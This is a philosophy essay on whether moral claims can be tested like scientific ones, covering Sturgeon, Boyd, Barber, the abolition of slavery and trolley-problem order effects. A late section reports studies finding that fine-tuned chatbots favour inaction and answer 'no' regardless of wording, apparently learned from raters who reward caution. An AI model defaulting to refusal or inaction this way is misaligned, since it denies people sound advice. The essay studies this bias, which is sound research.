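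The example fails Kitcher's stricter requirement, because nobody has independent evidence about when the Absolute smiles. Zangwill argues that moral claims fail it too. In Sturgeon's example, the auxiliary hypothesis that killing is always wrong is itself a moral claim. Someone who doubts that people can know moral truths will doubt this claim as much as the utilitarian principle.

Yasenchuk finds a more specific problem. Many utilitarians who accept the first premise think that only a worse balance of pleasure over pain makes an act wrong. Their only reason to accept the second premise would be that killing always produces a worse balance, but the test is supposed to establish whether it does. If they accept the premise because killing destroys a person's plans, they have already rejected their theory before looking at any evidence. They could avoid this only if killing had some other wrong-making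 feature that always accompanied a worse balance, and Yasenchuk thinks such perfect matches are unlikely. He argues that Brink's own theory, on which the right act is the one that produces the most human welfare, has the same problem.

### What an independent moral test can show

The best realist reply is that an auxiliary hypothesis need only be independent of the claim under test, not of the whole subject. Perrin, after all, relied on other parts of physics to test a claim in physics. Brink gives a moral example in which the auxiliary seems independent enough. Suppose we want to test the principle that good people keep their promises even at great personal cost. We base our belief that Zenobia is a good person on, say, how she treats her neighbours, not on any promises she has kept. We can then predict that she will keep a costly promise to Zelda, and see whether she does.

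Yasenchuk accepts that this example can satisfy the independence requirement. He still doubts that it tests the principle, because Zenobia's upbringing might explain her behaviour better than her goodness does. This is essentially Harman's objection again, and Sturgeon would reply that her goodness may consist partly in the traits her upbringing gave her.

Even if Sturgeon is right about that, there is still a problem. A society of warriors might believe that good men avenge every insult. They identify good men by their courage and loyalty, predict that these men will take revenge, and are right. They have learned that courage, loyalty and vengefulness go together in their society, but not that revenge is good. Similarly, Zenobia's behaviour is evidence that kind people are reliable, but we can treat it as evidence about goodness only if we already believe that kindness is part of being good.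 Perrin's opponents could count his grains without believing in atoms, but the warriors would not choose Zenobia as an example of a good person.

Boyd's theory of goodness offers a way to reduce this dependence. If goodness consists of human goods that support one another, many of the auxiliaries are ordinary factual claims, such as that lonely people become ill more often. Doctors can test these claims without taking a view about morality, so they can supply independent evidence about which human goods support one another. They can't supply such evidence that goodness consists of these goods. Lenman's examples of moral progress have a similar limitation, since they would impress only people who already share our moral views.

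### Why moral beliefs do not count against science

Barber (2013), in *Science's Immunity to Moral Refutation*, argues that moral intuitions never count against a scientific finding. One might expect otherwise if moral intuitions are observations, since observations can count against theories in any field.

One of his examples concerns fish. Most people think it is permissible to eat them, but marine biologists have found that fish have behaviour and nerve structures like those associated with severe pain in humans. If it is wrong to cause unnecessary pain, and people can live happily without eating fish, these findings conflict with the common view. The research may be a reason to stop eating fish. But it would be absurd to conclude that fish don't feel much pain on the grounds that it is permissible to eat them.

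Barber thinks the moral belief is no evidence at all here. Even if the evidence for two scientific theories were almost equal, a moral belief that fitted only one of them would not be a reason to prefer that theory. He allows that a disturbing conclusion can be a reason to check a study more carefully, especially in a field with a history of racist research, but the critic still has to find something wrong with the study.

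Moral anti-realists can explain this easily, since they deny that moral beliefs are a reliable source of objective truths. Barber leans towards realism, but he finds only one plausible realist explanation. Suppose you want pizza and believe there is a pizzeria in the nearest town, so you conclude that you should go there. Then you vaguely remember hearing that it has closed. You cannot conclude that it must be open because you should go, since your only reason for going was that you thought it was open. In the same way, the belief that it is permissible to eat fish depends on the belief that this does not cause them much pain.

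If judgments about particular cases get all their support from general principles and non-moral facts, as this explanation implies, they cannot provide independent evidence for the principles. Our reaction to the surgeon might help us discover which principles we accept, but it could not show that they are true. Barber concludes that realists should start with principles they can know a priori. They would then have to give up both Brink's coherentism and the idea that intuitions are like observations.

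Sturgeon's explanations seem to be exceptions to Barber's rule. If oppression tends to make governments collapse, then evidence that an ancient government was oppressive is some evidence that it did not last. Barber replies that we can restate this inference without taking a moral position, for example by saying that people regarded the government as oppressive. Sturgeon's doubts about replacing moral terms apply here too, but even if he is right, such examples do not justify the argument about fish.

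In *Ought to Is*, Basl and Coons (2017) argue that realists can explain the fish example without making Barber's concession. They imagine a student who believes that it is never wrong to maximize utility (total well-being) and always wrong to kill an innocent child. From these beliefs, he claims to have discovered that killing an innocent child never maximizes utility. His reasoning has almost the same form as Sturgeon's test, except that Sturgeon would check the conclusion against the facts, while the student believes it because of his moral principles.

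Barber's explanation does not cover the student, who may have reached both principles without relying on any facts about the world. Basl and Coons point out that if the principles are true whatever the world is like, then killing an innocent child could never maximize utility. But we know it could in some circumstances, so at least one of the principles must be false.

Basl and Coons explain judgments about particular cases differently. Suppose a man wakes up, hears his hungry children and judges at once that he should get out of bed. If a bomb under the bed would explode when he moved, it would not be true that he should get up. But he cannot conclude from his judgment that there is no bomb, because he made the judgment assuming that nothing of the kind was there. Basl and Coons think this holds for moral judgments in general, and that we can know an act is right or wrong only if we, or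 someone we rely on, can find out the relevant non-moral facts in another way. They compare this to seeing that a painting is beautiful, which requires seeing its colours and shapes.

On this account, the man's judgment can be immediate and justified even if he has not inferred it from a principle. It can therefore count for or against principles, which Barber's solution rules out. Basl and Coons do not prove that all moral knowledge works like this, but their account fits the examples and requires realists to give up much less than Barber's does.

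It also makes moral intuitions less like observations. A thermometer can reveal a fever that nobody suspected, but an intuition about eating fish cannot reveal whether fish feel pain. The intuition is more like a valuer's estimate of a house she knows only from the owner's description. Her estimate may be excellent evidence of what a house fitting that description is worth, but it is no evidence that the description is accurate.

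## The abolition of slavery as a test of moral theories

Slaveholders had a reason to describe slavery favourably. Before the American Civil War, they wrote many volumes claiming that their slaves were contented and better treated than factory workers in the North. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson discusses these claims in a podcast interview, the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018). A reader who believed them might have judged slavery fairly mild. To check the claims, someone had to observe what slaves did and listen to what they said.

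Boyd thinks history is full of such observations, and that much moral knowledge is experimental because it rests on them.

### Political history as an experiment

Boyd's experiments are political and social changes that nobody arranged as experiments. For example, people could not find out how much they need art until some societies were rich enough to give at least a few classes the leisure to make and enjoy it. They also could not find out how democracy affects other human goods until democracies existed. Boyd adds that people could see "the depth of the moral peculiarity of slavery" only after the first limited democracies appeared.

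He gives this last step in one sentence, but we can reconstruct it as a test. Plato and many later writers believed that most people do best when their superiors rule them, and predicted that popular government would end in disorder or tyranny. Some popular governments did end that way, but others lasted for generations, with farmers and shopkeepers sitting on juries and choosing officials. The survival of these governments was a reason to give up the belief that ordinary people need masters. It also suggested that control over one's own life is a general human need, and that meeting it helps people meet their other needs.

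Slavery became harder to defend once ordinary men had governed themselves without disaster. When nearly everyone had to obey a superior, slaves could seem to be merely the lowest rank in a natural order. Now slaveholders had to explain why slaves could not govern themselves too.

Democracy alone did not show people that slavery was wrong, however. Athenian citizens governed themselves for most of two centuries and kept slaves throughout. In the American South, white men voted and owned slaves, and they explained the difference in status by race. In effect, they protected the old belief that slavery was acceptable with the auxiliary hypothesis that Africans lacked the capacity for freedom. Some eighteenth-century critics of slavery argued instead that enslavement caused any ignorance or apathy observers saw in slaves. The two explanations make different predictions about how people will live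 once they are free.

Another of Boyd's examples shows how hard such experiments are to interpret. Writing in the 1980s, he thought the first socialist societies were only beginning to provide data on how equality affects human goods. Most of the European ones soon collapsed, and people still disagree about whether the cause was equality, central planning or one-party rule. Boyd calls these experiments "messy" and thinks class interests often distort what people conclude from them.

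### What British emancipation tested

Drescher writes in *The Mighty Experiment* that people in the mid-eighteenth century regarded the transatlantic slave trade as necessary to the economies of Europe and the Americas. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807, and in 1833 it voted to free the slaves in most of the empire from August 1834. Most of them still had to work for their former owners as "apprentices", without pay for most of the week, until apprenticeship ended in 1838. In 1853 the Westminster Review called emancipation England's "great philanthropic experiment".

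Before slavery ended, some abolitionists predicted that free workers would produce sugar more cheaply than slaves, as Adam Smith's views on free labour implied. Planters predicted that freed people would abandon the estates and the industry would collapse.

Antigua's legislature had skipped apprenticeship and freed its slaves at once. *The West Indies in 1837*, an abolitionist account, reported that cultivation there had continued successfully and suggested that the same could have happened in Jamaica. But Antigua had little unoccupied land, so freed people had few alternatives to plantation work. In Jamaica, many left to farm for themselves and sugar production fell sharply, so the planters' forecast was closer to the truth than the abolitionists'. Disappointed abolitionists generally blamed the planters and the government, and kept their theory of free labour.

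When sugar production fell after abolition, very few abolitionists concluded that slavery had been right. The fall counted only against the claim that abolition would cost little, because the belief that slavery wronged slaves did not imply that free people would grow as much sugar. So their keeping that belief does not support the charge a critic might make, that they were never really testing it. It would have been more troubling for abolitionists if large numbers of freed people had asked to be slaves again.

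Officials and reformers nevertheless judged the experiment largely by how much sugar it produced. *Emancipation to Indenture* argues that abolitionists, the Colonial Office and Parliament deliberately chose to preserve plantation agriculture, but not simply to protect the planters, whose interests the government repeatedly overrode. A family that left an estate for a plot in the hills was a failure when judged by sugar production, though it had probably succeeded by its own standards.

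In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) compares how freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States fought over the terms of their work. She argues that in all three places their participation produced more freedom than many white abolitionists would have granted based on a priori moral arguments. It also partly corrected white people's racist beliefs about them. On her account, emancipation therefore changed people's beliefs about what freedom included and who could live freely.

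| Belief | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people need superiors to rule them | Popular government soon fails | Some popular governments lasted for generations |
| Slaves are better off than free workers | Few slaves leave, and some free workers ask to join them | Slaves kept escaping, and free workers did not ask to be slaves |
| Free labour is cheaper than slave labour | Sugar production holds up | It held up in Antigua and fell in Jamaica |
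| Freedom means working for wages on the same estates | Freed people accept this arrangement | Many left, or fought for better terms |

### Anderson's evidence from slaves

Nearly everyone now believes that people have a right not to be enslaved. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) asks how we can know that people learned this, without assuming that our present beliefs are correct. Her answer in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023) is to evaluate the process that changed people's minds. If the change came about through learning, we have reason to think it was progress. She argues that people can learn better moral rules by reducing bias and by carrying out experiments in living, in which they live under a set of rules and find out whether they can accept the consequences.

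Anderson compares the correction of moral bias to a double-blind drug trial, in which neither doctors nor patients know who is receiving the drug. Blinding makes the result more trustworthy by removing the effects of wishful thinking, though it doesn't guarantee that the result is true. The moral judgments that most need correction are those that powerful people make about rules that benefit them. These people need to face criticism from those they rule, but she thinks they usually ignore it until strikes, boycotts or other disruption prevent them from carrying on as usual.

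One of Anderson's examples is the French philosopher Condorcet, who attacked slavery in the eighteenth century. He wanted women to have equal rights at once, because he thought anything less violated their rights. He agreed that slavery violated slaves' rights, but proposed a gradual emancipation that would have kept most of them in slavery for decades, partly to spare their owners from ruin. Anderson concludes that he was biased. The inconsistency is good evidence of bias, although Condorcet could have replied that freeing slaves would disrupt the economy more than letting women vote.

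Anderson thinks Condorcet's mistake shows the limits of working out answers in one's head. People often regret even careful, fully informed decisions. She thinks we should trust our reactions to imaginary cases even less, since nothing depends on them. She also argues that reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists, because they shared too many authoritarian, biblical and racist premises with their opponents.

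Her best evidence against the slaveholders is the direction people fled. Slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not move south to become slaves. Suppose the chance of this pattern was 90% if slaves were worse off than free workers, and 1% if they were better off. The likelihood ratio is then 90. That other slaves stayed does not weaken this evidence much, since they faced patrols, dogs and the loss of their families if they ran.

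Escape is also better evidence than a statement, because escaping was so dangerous. Rawls's filter would exclude the moral judgments of slaves, who stood to gain from abolition, along with those of their owners. But we can use an escape as evidence of what slavery was like without treating the person who escaped as an impartial judge.

By itself, this evidence shows only that slavery was bad for slaves. To conclude that it was wrong, Anderson relies on contractualism, the view that moral principles are ones that everyone could agree to live by together. If contractualism is true, mass resistance is direct evidence that slavery is wrong. But an aristocrat who thinks the consent of inferiors does not matter can accept all her historical evidence and still reject the conclusion. Her method also helps less with victims who cannot take part in moral argument, such as a cat that children set on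 fire, which can try to escape but cannot criticize the children or organize against them.

### Whether injustice helped to end slavery

The political philosopher Joshua Cohen gives the resistance of slaves a different role. He argues that the injustice of slavery helped cause its disappearance. As Blake (2012) summarizes the argument in a review of *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, slavery was unjust because it was opposed to the slaves' material well-being, autonomy and dignity. These facts led slaves to resist, which made slavery costly to maintain, and led other people to oppose it on moral grounds.

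Historical evidence supports both parts of this explanation. Tens of thousands of slaves rebelled in Jamaica at Christmas 1831, less than two years before Parliament voted for emancipation. Moral opposition is harder to separate from economic interest. The historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean colonies declined. An article in The New York Review of Books reports Drescher's contrary finding that the British slave system was still expanding in 1807. The colonies' share of British trade was near its peak, and Britain could have come close to monopolizing the slave trade. If Drescher is right, Parliament gave up something profitable, which makes moral opposition a more plausible cause of the 1807 ban.

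Cohen's explanation passes Sturgeon's counterfactual test, since a system that had met the slaves' needs would have provoked less resistance. Slavery's injustice could therefore help explain why it ended, but it cannot explain why it ended when it did, because slavery was just as unjust in the many centuries when it flourished. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown defended the view that abolition was not inevitable.

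Blake thinks injustice is a weak explanation even of long-term outcomes, because people are very good at persuading themselves that an unjust institution is just. He considers economic inequality in the United States unjust, yet many poorer Americans vote against policies that would reduce it. He also questions how completely slavery disappeared. After federal troops left the South, white Southerners used Jim Crow segregation to bring back much of what had made slavery repugnant.

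These objections are compatible with a modest version of Cohen's claim. Frustrating people's basic needs tends to create resistance, and in the case of slavery this resistance mattered. But a defender of slavery could accept that and regard resistance as one of the drawbacks of a just institution.

### Aircraft and abolition

Lenman thinks the whole appeal to moral progress is circular. Boyd says moral words refer to whatever natural properties best explain the success of moral thinking in achieving its aims. To apply Boyd's account, we have to know what counts as success.

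Lenman illustrates this by imagining that he invites Plato and Aristotle to tea. Aeroplanes would impress them whatever they believed about mechanics, but they would admire abolition and democracy only if they already shared our values. He concludes that almost any change in moral outlook looks like progress to the people who hold the resulting outlook, and that this would have been just as true if slavery had spread instead.

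People tend to approve of the values they grew up with whether or not those values are an improvement. Their approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it is almost no evidence that the values are better. Kuhn similarly observed that the winners of a scientific revolution will hardly describe their victory as a step backwards. But scientists can also point to things like aircraft, which people can see working even if they reject the theory behind them.

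Boyd lets the judgments of expert practitioners indicate what counts as an achievement. Lenman replies that today's experts will count abolition as one because they share today's values. This doesn't disturb Lenman, since he thinks moral standards come from people's own attitudes and commitments, but a realist needs the experts to be right by some further standard.

### What would have looked the same either way

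Lenman is right about the approval of later generations, but not everything in his alternative history would be different. If slavery had spread and its supporters had written all the books, slaves would presumably still have run away from their owners, and free workers still would not have asked to be bought. The slaves' resistance was also evidence at the time, before anybody knew which side would win.

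Anderson's emphasis on process can also distinguish the two histories. If slavery had spread because its beneficiaries silenced its victims, she would not count the change as learning, however much later generations approved of it. People in that world might reject her standard, but they could not easily reject the idea behind it, that people need a check on their judgment when their own interests are at stake. Aristotle himself wrote in the *Politics* that most people are bad judges in their own case.

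Aristotle might also have found more to think about than Lenman suggests. He defended slavery partly on the factual claims that some people lack the capacity to deliberate about their own lives and that slavery benefits them. A report of former slaves running farms, churches and governments would bear directly on these claims. He could respond that those people were never natural slaves, since he accepted that war sometimes enslaves the wrong people. But if he said the same about every group that was freed, he would eventually have no one left to call a natural slave.

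Aristotle also wrote that masters would have no need of slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Modern textile machinery would therefore remove one of his reasons for keeping slaves, but it would give him no reason to think slavery had been unjust in Athens, where weaving was still done by hand.

Plato's case is similar. Democracies that have lasted for generations are evidence against his expectation that democracy leads to tyranny, but not against his belief that the wise have a better claim to rule than the ignorant. Both men agreed with modern democrats about some human needs, so they could welcome the fall in child deaths. But they disagreed with modern democrats about how much the needs of different people matter and who should decide how to meet them.

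Boyd responds by accepting that moral inquiry has practical aims. Lenman quotes his suggestion that theories of the good have the form "If you want to achieve the aims of moral practice, classify things this way". Similarly, a doctor can discover which treatments restore health without proving that everyone ought to want health, and few people think this makes medicine less factual. If the aim of moral practice is to meet people's needs, abolishing slavery is a success in the same sense as preventing a disease.

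Lenman objects that people might have many competing aims, each with its own way of classifying acts as good or bad. A realist should be able to say which aim is correct. Boyd separates the study of what "good" refers to from the process of satisfying ourselves that we admire what it refers to. Lenman finds that Boyd says little about this process, and that what he does say sounds like the constructivism Boyd rejects. This criticism is fair, because someone who wants morality to settle which aims to have will not be satisfied with advice on how to achieve the aims of moral practice.

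The gap mattered less in the actual dispute over abolition than it would at Lenman's tea party. Slaveholders wrote many books claiming that their slaves were happy, which they would hardly have done if they had thought their readers did not care. Boyd argued that kings could exploit the language of rights only because people also used it to discuss real needs, and the same applies to slaveholders' talk of happiness. Since both sides professed concern for the welfare of slaves, escapes and testimony could count against slavery without anyone first assuming that slavery was wrong. A reader could recognize that slaves were escaping without believing in equality, just as Perrin's opponents could count his grains without believing in atoms. The comparison with science fails for an opponent who openly says that the welfare of slaves does not matter, because such a person could accept that slaves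 were escaping without counting it as evidence against slavery.

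## Trolley problems and the reliability of trained moral judgment

Slaveholders could learn from slaves' escapes that they were wrong about slavery. Philosophers who misjudge an imaginary case get no such correction, yet they test many of their principles on these cases. If moral intuitions are trained judgments, as Boyd thinks, years of training should at least make philosophers' verdicts on such cases steadier than other people's.

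### The switch and the footbridge

Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson wrote the classic papers on trolley problems. In two of these problems, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can save them by diverting it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, she can save them only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack off a bridge and into its path. Either action kills one person and saves five, but people generally think that pushing the hiker is much worse.

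The doctrine of double effect would explain the difference. It holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause a death as a side effect. The hiker's body stops the boxcar, whereas the person on the sidetrack contributes nothing to the rescue. If people's verdicts on the two cases are reliable, they support the doctrine.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that verdicts on trolley cases depend partly on which case people read first. They gave pairs of cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. In *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, Schwitzgebel (2011) reports that 54% of the philosophers rated the two kinds of act equally if they read the switch case first, and 73% if they read it second. Among philosophers with a PhD who worked in ethics, the figures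 were 50% and 75%. People who had just condemned the push were more inclined to condemn flipping the switch, but those who had just approved of flipping the switch mostly still condemned the push. The comparison groups shifted by similar amounts.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the experiment in conditions that should have favoured experts. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated the act in the switch case and in one other case, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The other case was the footbridge for half of them and, for the rest, a version in which the rescuer pulls a lever that drops the victim through a trapdoor. A random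 half of the participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, with instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

Flipping the switch got an average rating of 3.2 from people who judged it first and 4.2 from people who judged it second, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The average for pushing the hiker differed by only 0.3 points. The table gives the percentage of people who rated both acts equally.

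| Participants and cases | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, switch and footbridge | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, switch and trapdoor | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics, both pairs | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, both pairs | 42% | 52% |

Philosophers were about as easily swayed by the order of the cases as everyone else. The larger shift among ethics specialists could be chance, since this comparison included only 99 of them, but there is no sign that specializing made them steadier. People told to reflect took about twice as long and distinguished more often between the two acts, but the order affected them just as much.

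The order of the cases was random, so the gap between the columns shows roughly how many answers depended on it. At least 21% of the people who compared the switch with the footbridge would have answered differently if they had read the cases in the opposite order, while the order may have made no difference to the other 79%.

The same study found an even larger effect of wording. In one case, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme will save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read that 600 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the description mentioned people saved, and 79% when it mentioned deaths. For non-philosophers, the figures were 43% and 83%.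 Philosophers who already knew about research on such wording effects did no better.

Unsteady verdicts would be a particular problem for reflective equilibrium if people then adjusted their principles to match. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who read the switch case first accepted the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who read it second. But the 2015 study found no such difference (59% and 62%), so the evidence that order changes philosophers' principles as well as their verdicts is weak.

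### The defence of moral expertise

Before experiments tested philosophers' own intuitions, philosophers could reply to evidence about ordinary people's biases by pointing to their training. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that moral philosophers have an advantage over most people because they are practised at spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts and can think about moral questions full time. Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich point out that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and less sensitive to irrelevant factors. In their own experiments, philosophers' verdicts on an act depended on whether they imagined doing it themselves or watching someone else do it. Non-philosophers showed an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction, so the philosophers' intuitions were different but no less sensitive to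 this irrelevant factor.

Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* notes that researchers can easily check the defence by giving philosophers the tests that ordinary people failed. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann did this for five biases. They found that expert ethicists showed some of them but sometimes did slightly better than other people, so training may help a little.

Another reply is that people may learn something from the first case that bears on the second. Someone who has just thought about pushing a hiker to his death may notice for the first time that flipping a switch also kills a person. This could reasonably explain a change in a beginner's verdict, but a specialist in ethics has usually known both cases for years. Nor does this reply explain why "200 saved" and "600 die" should lead to different choices. David Mandel suggests that people may read "200 will be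 saved" as "at least 200", which would make it rational to choose differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that experts would know the numbers were exact, and that if Mandel were right, the wording should have mattered as much in the second case people read as in the first, but it did not.

The philosopher Regina Rini finds it odd that the experts had to form a fresh judgment at all. If Singer were asked whether people should give to famine relief, he would remember what he has been saying for decades. Rini suspects that the philosophers whose answers shifted had never settled on a view and would not rest an argument on their intuition. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to test this in 2015 by asking participants whether they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Those who said they had were just as easily swayed. Rini replies that few professionals will describe their own opinions as unstable,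 so the right people to test are philosophers who have relied on a particular intuition in their work. Nobody seems to have run that test, which remains the best hope for the defence.

A modest order effect does not make a judgment worthless, since order also affects what people see and hear. But people can use a ruler to check whether the order in which they saw two lines misled them about their length, while philosophers have no similar way to check their verdict on the footbridge case.

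### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein long disagreed about expert intuition. Kahneman studied its failures, and Klein admired the snap decisions of firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. There must be regular connections between what the expert can notice and what will happen, and she must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Neonatal intensive care nurses sometimes recognize a dangerous infection before a blood test detects it, because infected babies tend to look different and the nurses soon find out which babies were ill. Stock pickers and people who make long-term political forecasts usually fail to meet one or both conditions. They often feel just as confident as experts who meet both, and Kahneman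 and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

Studying trolley problems does not meet the second condition. No event shows a philosopher that her verdict on the footbridge case was wrong. Colleagues and referees do raise objections, but they mostly learned from the same cases and teachers, so their errors may have the same source as hers. Their feedback can teach her to give verdicts that other philosophers respect, whether or not those verdicts are true.

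Everyday life provides better feedback than trolley problems do. A parent who breaks a promise may find the next day that her child no longer believes her, and a doctor can see which ways of giving bad news leave families in despair. Boyd would count this as feedback about goodness, though a critic will say that it is only about trust and distress. Either way, it is independent of people's moral intuitions and can correct them. It also comes much faster than feedback on institutions such as slavery, which took generations to emerge.

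On Boyd's view, then, we should expect people's judgments to be steadiest about the kinds of conduct whose results they often see. Unsteady judgments about runaway boxcars would not be surprising, and since Boyd thinks many contrived cases have no definite answer, there may be no right answer for philosophers to find. This protects his theory from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results, but it also makes contrived cases less useful for choosing between moral principles. Philosophers use them for that purpose because everyday cases rarely distinguish between the principles.

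### Biases that training can add

Developers give language models far more feedback than any philosopher receives. They first pretrain a model on human writing, then fine-tune it, often using people's ratings, to behave as a helpful chatbot. We can call the immediate moral verdict of a model trained this way a distilled intuition.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared language models' moral judgments with people's. An earlier version circulated in 2024 as *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. In the first of four studies, 285 people from a representative American sample and four models considered 22 problems. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group. People often show omission bias,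 meaning they judge harm they cause by acting more harshly than harm they allow by doing nothing. The models showed this bias more strongly than people did, and usually recommended doing nothing.

A second study, with 474 people, replicated this and found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A third, with 491 people, found both biases in everyday problems adapted from an internet forum. For example, if your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, changing the question this way shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. People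 chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it did not.

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. As Dolan (2025) explains in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, one version was only pretrained, one was the ordinary chatbot, and the third, called Centaur, was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes/no biases. This evidence comes from one model family, but it suggests that the models did not learn their tendency to answer "no" from human writing. They probably acquired it when developers trained them to give answers that people would approve of.

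Feedback therefore has to depend on whether the answer was right, as well as being prompt and plentiful. A rater who prefers cautious replies rewards caution even when it is a mistake.

The models in that study date from 2024, but newer ones still have the problem. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten frontier models about 1.35 million times. Huang separately varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing, which option came first, and whether the options were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale where the strongest possible bias is 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning switched off, had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased in the usual test, but neutral labels revealed a bias of 0.42 towards endorsing whatever the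 question proposed. All ten models showed some bias of this kind.

The models' judgments were nevertheless fairly stable. When Huang asked them to rate how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 different combinations of scale and wording, their answers varied much less. The decisions they wrote in their own words mostly agreed with these ratings. Much of the instability came from requiring a yes or a no. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) had found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's verdict.

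A shift in verdict is not always a fault, since a good judge changes her verdict when something morally important changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added details to dilemmas about breaking moral rules, such as replacing a stranger with a family member. Most of the shifts made the 22 models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. People shifted too, but they responded most to family ties, whereas most models responded most to explicit statements of the benefits. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change its verdicts when people did. Agreement on a fixed set of cases is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what people are responding to.

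### Models that write like philosophers

For *MoReBench* (2025), Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues had philosophers list the points that a good moral analysis should cover for each of 1,000 dilemmas. When models analysed these dilemmas, even the best covered only about 60% to 75% of the points.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this comparison unfair because the philosophers had set out to list every relevant point and the models had not, so they asked models to write rubrics too. On a sample of 100 cases, the rubrics from three frontier models captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of what the philosophers had included. In a comparison of 11 models on cases chosen to favour the philosophers, points found only in the models' rubrics outnumbered points found only in the philosophers' by more than two to one. They also argued that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were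 too specific by the benchmark's own standard. After they had these rewritten in more general terms, the average score for the models' original analyses rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

The rewriting is the least convincing part of the study, since general criteria are easier to satisfy and the study used language models to choose which ones to change. The rubric comparison is stronger evidence that models can identify the considerations that matter to philosophers. But Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured 85.7% of the philosophers' points, more than the far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test therefore probably measures familiarity with considerations people raise, which models can easily learn from human writing. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a good rubric does not show that a model will reach a sensible decision, or do so for the right reasons.

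Lazar concludes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a broader account of this research, that developers have solved or could solve the problem of reasoning well about a single written case, and that coherence across cases is now the harder problem. His lab has since tried video as well as text. To test coherence, he and two colleagues wrote seven versions of a statement, steadily increasing some good or bad feature, and asked models to choose between each version and a fixed alternative. A coherent model should choose the statement more often as it becomes more attractive. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, and a model with only pretraining scored 10%. Fine-tuning apparently made models much more coherent here, although it seems to have made Llama less consistent in answering yes/no questions.

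### Why steadiness is not access to moral facts

Lazar evaluates whether a model's answer to a dilemma is reasonable, without assuming that the dilemma has an objectively correct answer. This is a sensible way to test an adviser in a society where people disagree about morality, but a realist also wants to know whether the answers are true. Most tests don't determine this. Of the 69 evaluations that Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed in *Beyond Verdicts*, 75% compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgments of ordinary people or experts, and 41% checked whether the verdicts were consistent.

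Skill in moral reasoning does not guarantee stable judgments. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments could have explained the doctrine of double effect better than almost anyone, yet the order of two cases still influenced their judgments. Stable judgments can also be false, since Kelly and McGrath's random killer might give the same verdict however the cases were ordered or worded. And someone might be good at noticing moral facts without being very good at arguing about them. A nurse who can tell at once that a patient feels humiliated may be unable to say which principle the staff have broken.

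Steadying a model's moral judgment can make its answers stronger evidence. Suppose that, when asked whether an act is permissible, a model answers "no" out of habit half the time and otherwise gives its actual judgment, which is correct for 80% of wrong acts and 80% of permissible ones. It will answer "no" for 90% of wrong acts (50% from habit and 40% from judgment) and 60% of permissible ones (50% and 10%). The likelihood ratio of a "no" in favour of the act being wrong is then 90/60, or only 1.5. If developers removed the habit, the ratio would rise to 80/20, or 4.

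Suppose instead that the model's opinions are right only half the time. It will say "no" to 75% of wrong acts and 75% of permissible ones, or to half of each without the habit, so the ratio is 1 either way. Better training can remove the effects of wording and order from a judgment, and Huang's methods can reveal the underlying opinion. Finding out whether that opinion's ratio is 4 or 1 would require evidence about which acts are wrong that did not come from the same human judgments.

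## Hopi treatment of animals and persistent moral disagreement

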